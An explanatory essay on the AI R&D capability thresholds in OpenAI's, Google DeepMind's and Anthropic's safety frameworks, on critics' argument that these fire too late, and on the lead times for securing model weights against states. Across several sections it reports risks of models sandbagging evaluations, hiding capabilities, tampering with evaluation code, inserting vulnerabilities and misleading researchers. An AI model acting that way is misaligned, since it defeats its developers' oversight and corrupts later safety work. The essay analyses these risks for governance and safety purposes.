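# The argument that AI R&D thresholds trigger too late to matter

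## What are AI R&D thresholds, and what must happen when one is crossed?

An AI R&D threshold is a level of ability to automate or speed up AI research and development at which an AI developer has promised, or at least recommended, stronger safeguards. The thresholds are part of a developer's frontier safety framework, a public policy that sets out which capabilities call for which safeguards. Three of the companies that build the most capable AI models have published such thresholds: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, in its Preparedness Framework; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, in its Frontier Safety Framework; and Anthropic, which makes Claude, in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

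Critics argue that these thresholds come too late to matter because the safeguards take years to build, a developer may notice only afterwards that it has crossed a threshold, and AI progress may by then be accelerating, leaving less time than the safeguards need. The strength of this argument depends a good deal on what counts as crossing a threshold, what baseline is used, and what the developer has committed to do next. These terms differ between the three companies, and Anthropic has rewritten its own several times.

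### If this capability, then these safeguards

Anthropic released the first version of its policy in September 2023, based on a design that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had introduced. The second version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), shows most plainly how the rules work. Each rule pairs a capability threshold, which determines when protections must increase, with required safeguards, which determine by how much. For example, lighter protection is enough until a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon. Anthropic must then protect the model's weights (its learned numbers) against theft by non-state attackers and make the product robust against persistent attempts at misuse.

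Anthropic says it built the policy this way to keep safeguards proportional to risk. The strictest safeguards apply to the riskiest models, and weaker models stay easy to work with. This makes the placement of the threshold important, because every safeguard has a lead time, meaning the time between the decision to build it and the day it is in place. If a safeguard takes two years to build and a company starts only when the capability appears, the company will have the capability without the safeguard for two years, unless it stops work in the meantime.

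A threshold "fires" when the developer declares it crossed, or treats it as crossed, which makes the safeguards mandatory. Developers may have to treat a threshold as crossed because nobody can measure these abilities exactly. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic had to show that each notably stronger model was sufficiently far below the threshold, and if it could not, it had to act as though the model had crossed. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead relies on positive evidence of a crossing. Certain scores on automated tests indicate a possible crossing, an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs those scores with other evidence, and the company's leadership makes the final decision, which the board of directors can reverse. OpenAI also commits to start work on safeguards once a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, so at least on paper this work can begin before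 the crossing and before any formal finding.

A "binding" commitment here is one that a company has imposed on itself and can amend. OpenAI and Anthropic also wrote in an exception for when a competitor lacks similar safeguards. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without them. The change must not meaningfully increase overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar clause in a footnote.

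### Why AI research has a threshold of its own

Most thresholds in these frameworks concern serious harm that a person could do with the model. The AI R&D threshold differs because it concerns the companies' own daily work. Anthropic added it in October 2024, reasoning that models able to advance AI development significantly could bring "rapid, unpredictable advances in AI" and outpace the company's ability to evaluate and address new risks. OpenAI gives a similar reason for its own top level, which is that research could accelerate until its current oversight practices no longer suffice. Unlike a model that crosses the biological threshold, which raises one risk, a model that greatly speeds up AI research brings every other threshold closer, including those for dangers that nobody has yet thought to test for.

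The extreme case is called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. Anthropic told prospective investors in November 2026 that it did not currently expect to be able to safely let Claude create its successors fully autonomously, without meaningful human oversight, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. That month, the company's chief executive listed speed limits on recursive self-improvement among five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

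The safeguards that go with AI R&D thresholds address two worries. The first is that someone will steal the weights of a model that can do AI research and use it to build a stronger model without the original developer's precautions, so the thresholds call for security. The second is that the model may have goals its developers did not intend. A model that writes much of the code for its successor is well placed to tamper with it, so the thresholds also call for alignment assurance, which is evidence and argument that a model will not pursue harmful goals of its own. Filters that stop a chatbot from explaining how to culture a pathogen do little about either problem.

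The security of model weights is usually measured on a five-level scale published in 2024 by RAND, an American research institute. The levels rank defences by the attackers they could stop. SL1 is enough against amateurs, SL3 against organised cybercriminals and insiders, SL4 against the standard operations of leading state hacking units, and SL5 against the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

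### The thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps the company's researchers as much as a very capable assistant for each of them would, one with the skills of a mid-career research engineer. OpenAI uses its researchers' situation in 2024 as the baseline. This definition describes how much help researchers get, without specifying how much faster models improve as a result.

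OpenAI's Critical threshold is the level of full automation, and either of two signs would indicate it. The first is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The second is that, for several months, each generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, takes one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives the example of four weeks per generation, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace.

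OpenAI calls the first sign a leading indicator and the second a lagging one. The leading indicator comes before the speed-up, so it gives more warning, but it is harder to pin down (OpenAI does not define "superhuman"). The lagging indicator is fairly concrete but can be read only once the speed-up has happened.

OpenAI meant the High threshold to trigger early preparation for the Critical one. It explains that Critical will require large investments in safety research, operations and security, and that the company must have made "significant progress" on them by the time it reaches High.

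The April 2025 text of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is still the one to use. In a separate document on legal compliance, published in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company began a rewrite in August. OpenAI does not appear to have published the result by the end of November.

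Google DeepMind also has two levels, in the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025). The acceleration level applies once developers have used AI to speed up AI development and progress has risen substantially above historical rates. It can therefore be reached only after the speed-up has happened, and DeepMind does not say how much counts as "substantially". The automation level applies to a model that can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Because this level depends on what a model can do, DeepMind could in principle establish that a model has reached it before any speed-up is visible.

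### How Anthropic's threshold changed

A model could meet Anthropic's October 2024 threshold in two ways. It could do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works only remotely, or it could bring about a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling means growth in effective compute, which combines the raw computation used to train a model with the gains from better algorithms, so that a training method twice as efficient counts the same as twice as many chips. Anthropic estimated that effective compute for the world's leading models grew about 35-fold per year between early 2018 and early 2024. It got this figure by multiplying three yearly factors: 4.2 for computation, 2.8 for algorithmic efficiency, and 3 for improvements made after the main training run.

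The threshold was two years of such growth in one year. Because growth compounds, that means 35 times 35, or 1,225, which the policy rounds to a thousandfold. Anthropic called the third factor an informal estimate, and squaring magnifies any error in it. With a factor of 2 instead of 3, the yearly rate would be about 24 and the threshold roughly 550. The figure is therefore less exact than it looks, but the underlying idea of a doubled pace does not depend on the arithmetic.

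The same policy set an earlier marker, the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic would count a model that could not yet do this as safely below the threshold. By the time a model could, Anthropic aimed to have the next security standard in place or nearly so, and to begin testing for the full threshold. Measuring models by the length of the tasks they can do has since become common. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled human four hours.

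In March 2025 (version 2.1), Anthropic split the threshold in two. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which followed in May, labels the entry-level researcher AI R&D-4 and dramatic acceleration AI R&D-5. The split also gave each level its own security standard. The 2024 text had set the ASL-3 standard (ASL stands for AI Safety Level) as a minimum for the whole threshold and added that Anthropic expected to need protection against states, especially in the case of dramatic acceleration. After the split, AI R&D-4 required only ASL-3, which protects against non-state attackers, while AI R&D-5 required ASL-4, which protects against states. ASL-3 falls near SL3 on RAND's scale, probably a little below it, because version 2.2 also took sophisticated insiders out of its scope. Anthropic also committed to making an affirmative case for AI R&D-4 and expected to make one for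 AI R&D-5. An affirmative case is its term for a written argument that identifies the most immediate risks from a model with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to an acceptable level.

Anthropic then replaced the whole structure with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026. The policy opens with recommendations for the entire industry, followed by a roadmap of the company's own safety goals and by regular risk reports. The ASL standards, which used to set the requirements, now have an appendix of notes. Anthropic explained that some of the later safeguards would be "difficult or impossible for Anthropic to accomplish unilaterally". The new threshold for acceleration was AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

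Readers saw that this could mean two things, and in April 2026 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) settled which. Anthropic meant a doubling of the rate of progress in AI capabilities as a whole, not of researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) presented this as a clarification that left the substance alone, but the choice of reading makes a large difference to when the threshold is crossed. Suppose Claude lets every researcher write and analyse experiments in half the time. The experiments still have to run on a limited stock of chips, and some of the extra ones will be worth little, so capabilities might improve only a fifth faster. That would cross the threshold if it measured productivity, but it would fall far short under the reading Anthropic chose.

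Versions 3.2 (April) and 3.3 (May) dealt with outside review and with chemical and biological weapons. The latest is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out the test as it stood in November, and it again has two routes. The first is a model able to do the work of the company's whole research staff, scientists and engineers alike, for a comparable price. That is a far higher bar than the single entry-level researcher of 2024 and 2025. The second is the doubling, with several conditions attached:

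- The pace must be double a baseline, and Anthropic uses two: the progress it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest extended progress it has actually seen without such help.
- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more chips.
- It must seem likely that the trend, if it continues, will bring even greater acceleration.

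Each condition screens out a false alarm but also adds something to establish before the threshold is met. The phrase "observe or expect" allows the threshold to be met earlier, because Anthropic can declare it met based on a forecast, without waiting for the doubling to appear in its data. Anthropic did so in November 2026.

These tests are easier to compare using a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI capabilities as a whole advance than in some baseline period. Anthropic's threshold is a multiplier of 2 and the lagging half of OpenAI's Critical level is a multiplier of 5, while DeepMind gives no figure. The baselines differ, so the two numbers can't be compared directly. Even so, OpenAI's lagging test requires a much larger speed-up than Anthropic's, and the speed-up must last several months.

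### What falls due at each threshold

The table includes Anthropic's 2025 thresholds, which are no longer in force, because they show what the company once treated as mandatory.

| Threshold | Security | Alignment assurance | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Binding: a list of "High" controls, with no RAND level | None listed for this threshold; a misalignment report is a "potential response" | None |
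| OpenAI, Critical | Binding in principle, standard unspecified | Binding in principle, standard unspecified | Binding: no further development until OpenAI has specified the standards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Recommended: SL3 | Safety case (a documented argument that the risk is acceptable) before release or large-scale internal use | Unspecified |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Recommended: SL4 | Safety case, as for acceleration | Unspecified |
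| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 (2025, replaced) | Binding: ASL-3 | Binding: affirmative case | Binding: no training or deployment without the safeguards |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-5 (2025, replaced) | Binding: at least ASL-4, contents unspecified | Expected: affirmative case | As for AI R&D-4 |
| Anthropic, doubling or full substitution (2026) | Planned: ambitious security research, records of critical development work | Planned: systematic alignment assessments, with progress set out in risk reports | At the company's discretion |

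OpenAI's High threshold probably has the least substantial requirements in the table. Its security controls are sensible and include layered defences, strict limits on who can reach the weights, round-the-clock monitoring and independent audits. But OpenAI does not specify which attackers these controls must stop, so an outsider cannot place them on RAND's scale. The lack of an alignment requirement is stranger, because OpenAI does require safeguards against misalignment before it widely deploys a model internally that reaches High in cybersecurity. The self-improvement row has no such requirement, even for a model that works as a research engineer for every member of staff. Elsewhere in the framework, in an entry on models that can act for long periods without direction, OpenAI names a misalignment report as a possible response for any model at High or above.

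OpenAI may well do more than this in practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes sandboxes for models during research, and alignment tests and close monitoring for models in internal use. But these are current practices, and OpenAI has not tied them to a self-improvement threshold in the framework.

The only outright halt now required is at the Critical threshold, where OpenAI must stop further development "until we have specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on version 2, pointed out that the company had set the threshold without deciding on the response. A separate clause requires that safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk during development. But OpenAI writes the standard, judges whether it has met it, and has said it expects to update the framework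 before any model reaches Critical.

The cybersecurity row has the same halt clause, and OpenAI has already had to apply it. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the company's Astra model Critical in cybersecurity and described stronger safeguards for its release. A Critical finding can therefore lead to release under new conditions within a short time. It is hard to say whether the same would happen for self-improvement, because the safeguards would have to address the model's own part in building its successor, rather than keep hackers away from a tool.

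Anthropic's current row lists the most planned work but imposes the fewest obligations. According to Zinner, the company plans to record critical AI development work and have AI search the records for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI. It also plans to assess alignment by examining models' internal workings and by adversarial testing, and to become better at finding ways around its own deployment safeguards than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined. These plans don't specify a security level that must be in place when the threshold is crossed. The more demanding measures are in the recommendations to the industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Version 3.1 added a sentence clarifying that the company remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, even where the policy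 does not require it.

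## Who says the thresholds fire too late, and how does the argument run?

Critics with quite different outlooks say the thresholds trigger too late. Outside raters have scored the companies' safety practices. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI far more capable than people, has attacked the frameworks' logic, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has gone through OpenAI's thresholds almost line by line. Most of them make only part of the argument.

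### The premises and the timing condition

The argument has four premises:

1. The safeguards have long lead times.
2. Detection lags behind capability. A developer declares a crossing some time after a model has the ability, because tests take time and can miss things.
3. AI progress may already be accelerating by then, since a model that meets an AI R&D threshold is one that speeds up AI research.
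4. The developer leaves most of the work on the safeguards until the threshold fires.

If all four hold, a safeguard that falls due at the threshold will probably arrive after people need it.

Critics often leave the late start unstated, but the argument falls apart without it. A company that began a four-year security programme four years ago has a long lead time and none of it left. What matters is the remaining lead time, meaning the part still to come on the day the threshold fires. A threshold is then early enough only if

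detection lag + remaining lead time ≤ gap between crossing and danger

The gap is the time between the day a model first has the capability and the day the lack of the safeguard could lead to serious harm. Its length depends on the danger. For theft it may be zero, because a spy can copy the weights as soon as they exist. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks what AI companies do about safety, argued in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* that a developer can't give safety much priority if rivals can immediately steal a model that greatly speeds up research. For sabotage by the model itself, the gap lasts until staff start using the model for real work, which may be only days. For dangers that come only with much stronger successors, the gap could be years.

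Even without lag or acceleration, a threshold can fail if safeguards have long lead times and the company starts on them late. If a safeguard takes two years to put in place and the danger is one year away, the safeguard will be late even if the company notices the crossing the same day and progress never speeds up.

Detection lag can also be enough to make a threshold trigger too late, but only for a safeguard that the company has ready and holds back until it declares a crossing. Expensive monitoring or strict limits on which employees can use the model might be such safeguards. If a safeguard is already running, late detection doesn't delay it.

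Acceleration alone can't make a threshold late. If the right safeguards are in place when a company crosses the threshold, they are in place however fast progress goes afterwards. Acceleration does shorten the gap, which makes any delay more serious. It also brings the next threshold closer, and the company must meet the same condition there with safeguards that are harder to build.

A company can also lengthen the gap by pausing training and use of the model until the safeguards are ready, because the model can't sabotage anything or help build a successor in the meantime. This is why critics who care about timing also care about promises to pause. A pause protects less against theft, because the weights are still on the company's servers, and it doesn't slow competitors.

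### A worked example

The inputs here are illustrative. Suppose a company declares a crossing half a year after it happened, and the safeguard then takes another two years. Two and a half years go by in all. If AI progress runs at a constant multiple of its ordinary pace throughout, the amount of ordinary progress that passes before the safeguard is ready is

progress multiplier × (detection lag + remaining lead time)

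The table shows the result for three multipliers, measured in years of ordinary progress. The last column assumes that AI help halves the lead time to one year.

| Progress multiplier | Lead time of two years | Lead time of one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no acceleration) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 7.5 |

The multiplier of 2 comes from Anthropic's current threshold, and the multiplier of 5 from the lagging indicator for OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI's High level sets no multiplier, and a model could plausibly reach it while progress is still near its ordinary pace, so the larger figures apply mainly to the upper thresholds.

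Five years' worth of progress makes the threshold late only if the danger arrives sooner than that. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the danger lies three years of ordinary progress beyond the threshold. With no acceleration, the gap is three calendar years, and the safeguard is ready with six months to spare. At a multiplier of 2, the gap shrinks to a year and a half, and the safeguard is a year late. At a multiplier of 5, the gap is about seven months. Detection takes six of those months, which leaves roughly five weeks for whatever the company still has to build.

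Halving the lead time means the safeguard is ready just in time at a multiplier of 2. More generally, if AI speeds up work on safeguards as much as it speeds up capabilities, no more progress happens during the lead time than would without any acceleration. At a multiplier of 5, the two-year lead time would shrink to about five months, and 4.5 years' worth of progress would pass instead of 12.5. Two of those years come from the lead time and the other 2.5 from the detection lag, which AI help with building the safeguard doesn't shorten.

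The result therefore depends heavily on how much AI helps with the safeguards themselves. AI can probably write security software much faster than a company can rebuild a data centre or vet its staff. The table also makes the simplifying assumption that the multiplier is constant, so it understates how much progress happens during the wait if progress keeps speeding up, and overstates it if the acceleration fades.

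### Have the companies started early enough?

Outsiders can at least partly check whether companies are starting late by looking at what they have prepared or promised in advance. On his website AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman (2025) rated seven companies on actions they could take to improve safety. In one category he asked whether each company was preparing to protect its weights and code by the time AI "massively boosts R&D", even against top-priority operations by the most capable attackers. That level of protection is roughly RAND's SL5. In this category he gave Google DeepMind 5%, Anthropic 3%, and OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek 0%.

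His 2025 scores for the three companies with published AI R&D thresholds show a pattern:

| What Stein-Perlman rated | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models for dangerous capabilities | 44% | 29% | 34% |
| Planning for dangerous capabilities to appear soon | 14% | 26% | 0% |
| Preparing for models that scheme against their developers | 4% | 8% | 3% |
| Protecting weights by the time AI greatly boosts research | 3% | 5% | 0% |

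All three companies did better at looking for danger than at preparing for it. A company in that position might learn promptly that a threshold had fired and still have most of its preparations to make.

These numbers are weak evidence, though. Stein-Perlman called the scores and weights largely judgment calls. When he announced this version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. He stopped maintaining it in September 2025, so the scores don't cover what the companies have built since then.

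Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each score, they gave the supporting passages, their reasoning, and a suggestion for improvement. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 51%, so the researchers think higher scores are feasible now.

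The median score was 18%, but the authors allow that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They scored whether a commitment appears in the document, not whether it is a good one or whether the company keeps it. Most of their complaints have little to do with timing and could apply even to a company whose thresholds fired years early. They object that companies describe acceptable risk in words like "severe" without defining them, have almost no process for finding unknown risks, and mostly lack an executive in charge of risk.

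Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds should include safety margins and that companies should specify their safeguards in advance, because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. They found that companies tend to promise to develop safeguards without saying what these will be. For loss of control, where a model acts against its developers' wishes and they can't stop it, the frameworks mostly describe open research directions. The remaining lead time therefore has to cover working out what to build as well as building it, and the research may take far longer than expected or fail.

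They also found that companies have the least to learn from each other about risk analysis, the part of a framework that includes setting thresholds. Copying the best existing commitments would bring a company to 75% on governance but only 28% on risk analysis, so a company that wanted a well-placed threshold would have to do much of the thinking itself.

The third rating is the most recent and the broadest. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies, using evidence gathered up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six domains. The evidence came from public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. The experts gave each company a letter grade for each domain they reviewed, and the institute averaged the results on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. Anthropic scored 2.66 (C+), OpenAI 2.28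 (C in the Index's table, C+ in its text) and Google DeepMind 2.01 (C). In early December 2026 the institute still listed this edition as current.

The overall grades are weak evidence about timing because they average over matters such as user privacy, whistleblowing and military contracts. The grades for safety frameworks are more relevant, and the three companies got a B-, a C+ and a C. But the reviewers mainly objected that few thresholds have numbers, that OpenAI's leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and that independent audits are rare. The Index also couldn't assess what companies spend on protecting weights, because they rarely disclose it. That lack of disclosure may also explain some of Stein-Perlman's zeroes.

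Two findings in the Index bear on the timing condition. First, OpenAI was the only company to disclose how external testing relates to its internal use of a model, and it indicated that outsiders finished testing only "after some period of broad internal use". This order is fairly harmless for biological weapons, since the public doesn't have the model yet, but it matters more for AI research, because the company's own staff are the users and the danger can begin as soon as they put the model to work on its successor. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI evaluate these risks before broad internal use.

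The Index also says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as they approach a red line, in some cases citing what competitors do. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the panel called this "moving the goalposts". Critics usually object to the broken promises, but the retreat also affects how late a threshold can fire. A late threshold can work if the company is certain to halt, at least where theft isn't the worry, but a company that might not halt needs the safeguards ready beforehand.

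Replacing a threshold's vague description with a measured rate of progress would make it clearer but could make it fire even later. The reviewers want numbers, but when the Future of Life Institute compared the frameworks for its 2025 evidence, it found that the AI R&D thresholds were mostly qualitative. The exceptions were Anthropic's AI R&D-5 and OpenAI's Critical level, which both put a figure on how fast AI improves. That rate is much easier to measure once the speed-up has happened. OpenAI's High level is vaguer, but a model can meet it before progress has sped up very much.

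### Thresholds set too high, and tests that miss

Mowshowitz argues directly that the thresholds are too high. He objects mainly to the lagging test for OpenAI's Critical level, which requires a fivefold speed-up that lasts several months. In a post from spring 2025, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he asks how many generations of models would pass before OpenAI knew it had met the test. At four weeks per generation, three months is enough for about three. He thinks there would be at least four, because each new model would help to build the next. If GPT-6 were the first model to cause such a speed-up, OpenAI might have GPT-9 or GPT-10 by the time it recognised the problem, which he calls "way too late".

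The arithmetic is correct, and better testing cannot remove the detection lag, because "several months" is part of the definition. If that means three months at five times the 2024 pace, fifteen months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace would occur before the test is met, and work on safeguards that waited for the test would start only then. Mowshowitz adds that, as he understands it, OpenAI means the lagging test only as a backstop. In that case, timely detection would depend mainly on the leading indicator, a superhuman research-scientist agent.

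Mowshowitz thinks this is very high too, and compares it with OpenAI's first framework, from 2023. Under that framework, a model reached the Critical level for autonomy if it could survive and copy itself profitably in the wild with little human instruction, escape from the company under its existing security, or do AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and checking a way to double computing efficiency. Mowshowitz regards each as an emergency well short of a superhuman researcher. If he is right, the Critical level in OpenAI's 2025 framework triggers later than the old one. How much later is less clear and depends on what OpenAI means by "superhuman", because the 2025 text also describes the Critical level as fully automated AI R&D, which sounds close to the third of the 2023 criteria.

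Mowshowitz says a high threshold makes sense if the company acts when it thinks it might be about to reach it, and he gives OpenAI credit for promising to start work on safeguards before the capabilities arrive. But he thinks OpenAI already needed the security controls on its High list while it was building the models of spring 2025, before there was anything more dangerous to steal. His disagreement with OpenAI is mainly about the late start, so a better threshold would only partly settle it.

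Collman, Rogero and Brewer are more worried about whether the thresholds will fire at all. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, published by MIRI, they reviewed five frameworks, including the versions that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by March 2025 and OpenAI's original from 2023. (They write for themselves, and MIRI doesn't endorse every view it publishes in the series.) Their largest complaint is about overall risk. They want each company to estimate the chance that it fails to anticipate or detect a dangerous capability, or fails to find an adequate safeguard, and to stop if the total is too high. None of the five companies set out a process for making these estimates.

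Part of their case is that tests can detect a capability late. A test gives a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompts or further training may later get more out of it. Collman and colleagues say companies often treat the result as an upper bound, as if a model that fails the test lacks the ability. The researchers also expect highly capable models to do badly on purpose, known as sandbagging, and they fear this most when capabilities leap suddenly. Testers may have only a narrow window, or none at all, to detect a given capability before models learn to hide it.

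If that is right, the detection lag has no upper limit. The threshold might never fire, and a safeguard that takes only a week to build wouldn't help much if the company waits for a finding before building it. The evidence for a closing window is fairly weak, though. The authors point to cases in which researchers found a worrying behaviour together with a model's attempts to conceal it. Those cases show that models sometimes conceal things, but in each one the researchers caught the concealment. The argument is strongest as a reason to set thresholds lower, where models are probably worse at hiding what they can do. The authors praise Anthropic for something similar, its attention to precursor abilities that should appear before the dangerous one.

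They are also sceptical about lead times. They think companies make "questionable assumptions" about producing working safeguards for complex AI agents within months or years because an honest assessment would scare off investors and invite regulation. This is a claim about motives, and they don't estimate how long the safeguards would take. Their point about pausing is easier to check. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to managing its plans and finances so that it could afford to pause training. By March 2025 Anthropic had removed that commitment but kept the promise to pause. A company that hasn't budgeted for a pause will find it harder to carry out, so the promise became a less dependable way to lengthen the gap.

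### The disagreement over OpenAI's High level

Stein-Perlman gives the companies low scores, but he thinks OpenAI's High level for self-improvement is not too high, because models below it aren't frightening in this respect. If he is right, the argument that thresholds trigger too late must apply mainly to the Critical level.

Mowshowitz is less comfortable with High, but his objections don't quite contradict this. He notes that a model could meet the definition by giving each researcher help about as valuable as an assistant's, without being able to do an assistant's whole job. That makes the threshold lower than it first sounds. He also objects to the 2024 baseline. He thinks the models of spring 2025 were already very close to High when measured against researchers in 2021, so OpenAI had in effect raised the threshold by using a later baseline. This would make High somewhat late if the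 help researchers already had in 2024 was itself dangerous, which seems unlikely. Stein-Perlman seems to have the better case on where the threshold should be.

But a well-placed threshold is useful only if the company does enough when it fires. At the High threshold, OpenAI's framework requires only security controls. Mowshowitz reads it as allowing OpenAI to sell access to anything short of a superhuman AI researcher once those controls are in place, though he doubts the company would want competitors to have such a model.

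OpenAI has since reached this point. On November 17, 2026, it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card*, a safety report on two new models. One of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, is the first model at the High level for self-improvement that OpenAI has released outside the company. OpenAI had already been using the model internally, and the announcement doesn't establish when a model inside the company first reached High.

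In the card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says a model could alter evaluation code or results, produce unsuitable training data, put vulnerabilities into research software, or mislead researchers about their experiments. Such work may look ordinary and cause no immediate harm, but if it gets past automated checks and human review, it could compromise the research and safety measures that OpenAI uses for later models.

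High may be more than an early warning for Critical, because a model at High could damage the safeguards that OpenAI will need at Critical, and nobody might notice until then. That damage could start when staff first use the model for research, so the relevant protections have to be working by then. OpenAI went further than its framework requires by expanding its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthening containment for internal training and evaluation. Mowshowitz praised the company for admitting that the model had reached High and called the measures "not nothing", but he doesn't expect them to be enough when they are needed most.

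OpenAI had also promised "significant progress" towards the Critical safeguards by this point, but we can only guess how much time remains to finish them. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195*, also from November 2026, that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue and nobody slows down, but also might not. If they do arrive within a year, and the safeguards take two years, as in the worked example, OpenAI would already have to be at least halfway through the work to finish in time.

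## How long does it take to secure a model against a state?

The two-year lead time in the worked example was an assumption. There are real estimates for security against state attackers, because governments have long experience of guarding secrets from one another and engineers know roughly what an AI company would have to build. Most of these estimates are two years or more. They are based on less evidence than their agreement suggests, but extra money and staff can't shorten some steps of the work by much.

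### What a thief gains

Someone who steals the weights of an ordinary chatbot gets a product that will soon be out of date. If the model can do AI research, the thief can also use it to build a better one. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, point out that such a thief wouldn't need to recruit talented human researchers, and that a system could go on improving after it leaked. The harm from a single theft could therefore keep growing for months or years.

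Painter (2025) argued in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that once AI can automate AI research, a company can no longer set an upper bound on what it expects its systems will soon be able to do. It couldn't rule out, for example, that they would soon help with biological weapons. Painter, METR's policy director, thinks a company in that position might need security against states.

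If a rival steals the weights, the developer also immediately loses its lead. The think tank IAPS estimates in *After Mythos* that China's AI developers are roughly seven to eight months behind the American frontier. An American company with a lead of that size could spend three or four months of it on slower, more careful work and still be ahead. After a theft, each month of caution would put the company a month behind. This is why Stein-Perlman thinks a developer whose models are easy to steal can't give safety much priority.

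Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, argued that people willing to steal a model are probably less cautious than the people who built it, and would be under pressure to scale it up quickly. Ladish used to work on security at Anthropic. Palisade Research, the nonprofit he now runs, studies the misuse of AI and removed the safety training from Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta, for a few hundred dollars. A thief could probably also remove whatever precautions a developer had trained into a stolen model.

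To become an AI power, someone who steals a model's weights also needs chips to run the model and train its successors. Even in the fast scenario that worries Clymer and colleagues, AI agents might need up to 100 times the compute that frontier developers use for training. Few criminals could get that much, but a state might.

### What the protection consists of

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at AI companies, to work out the minimum measures for each security level (SL) on its scale. SL4 calls for four independent layers of security and SL5 for eight. A model that could automate AI research would probably be among the top targets of the most capable intelligence services, so SL5 is the relevant level.

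The most detailed plan for reaching it is a draft standard from the Security Level 5 Task Force, a nonprofit project founded in March 2025. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to a billion dollars. They name a company close to fully automating AI research as a primary case for this level of protection. Their first draft mainly covers measures that a company must plan years in advance.

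The company does its development, training and internal work on a network with no connection to the outside world. Inside it, the weights sit in smaller enclaves, each within a single building, and hardware limits how fast data can leave. Frontier models take up terabytes, so the limit makes them slow to steal. If the weights fill two terabytes and the hardware lets out one megabyte a second, a thief would need about 23 days of continuous traffic to copy them. RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and barely disrupted legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would disrupt it severely.

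A company could add some of this equipment fairly quickly, but it would also have to change how it trains models. Anything larger than the limit has to leave the enclave on encrypted disks, which could rule out training one model across several distant data centres. Thiergart and colleagues invite suggestions for ways around this.

The rooms that hold the network follow American rules for handling top-secret material. Their walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier with no windows, and shielding keeps radio signals from leaking out. The racks that process the most sensitive models need their own shielding, which weakens emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Builders should include as much of the wider shielding as they can in the original construction. A company that has just finished an ordinary data centre has therefore already made some of its security decisions,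 probably for the life of the building.

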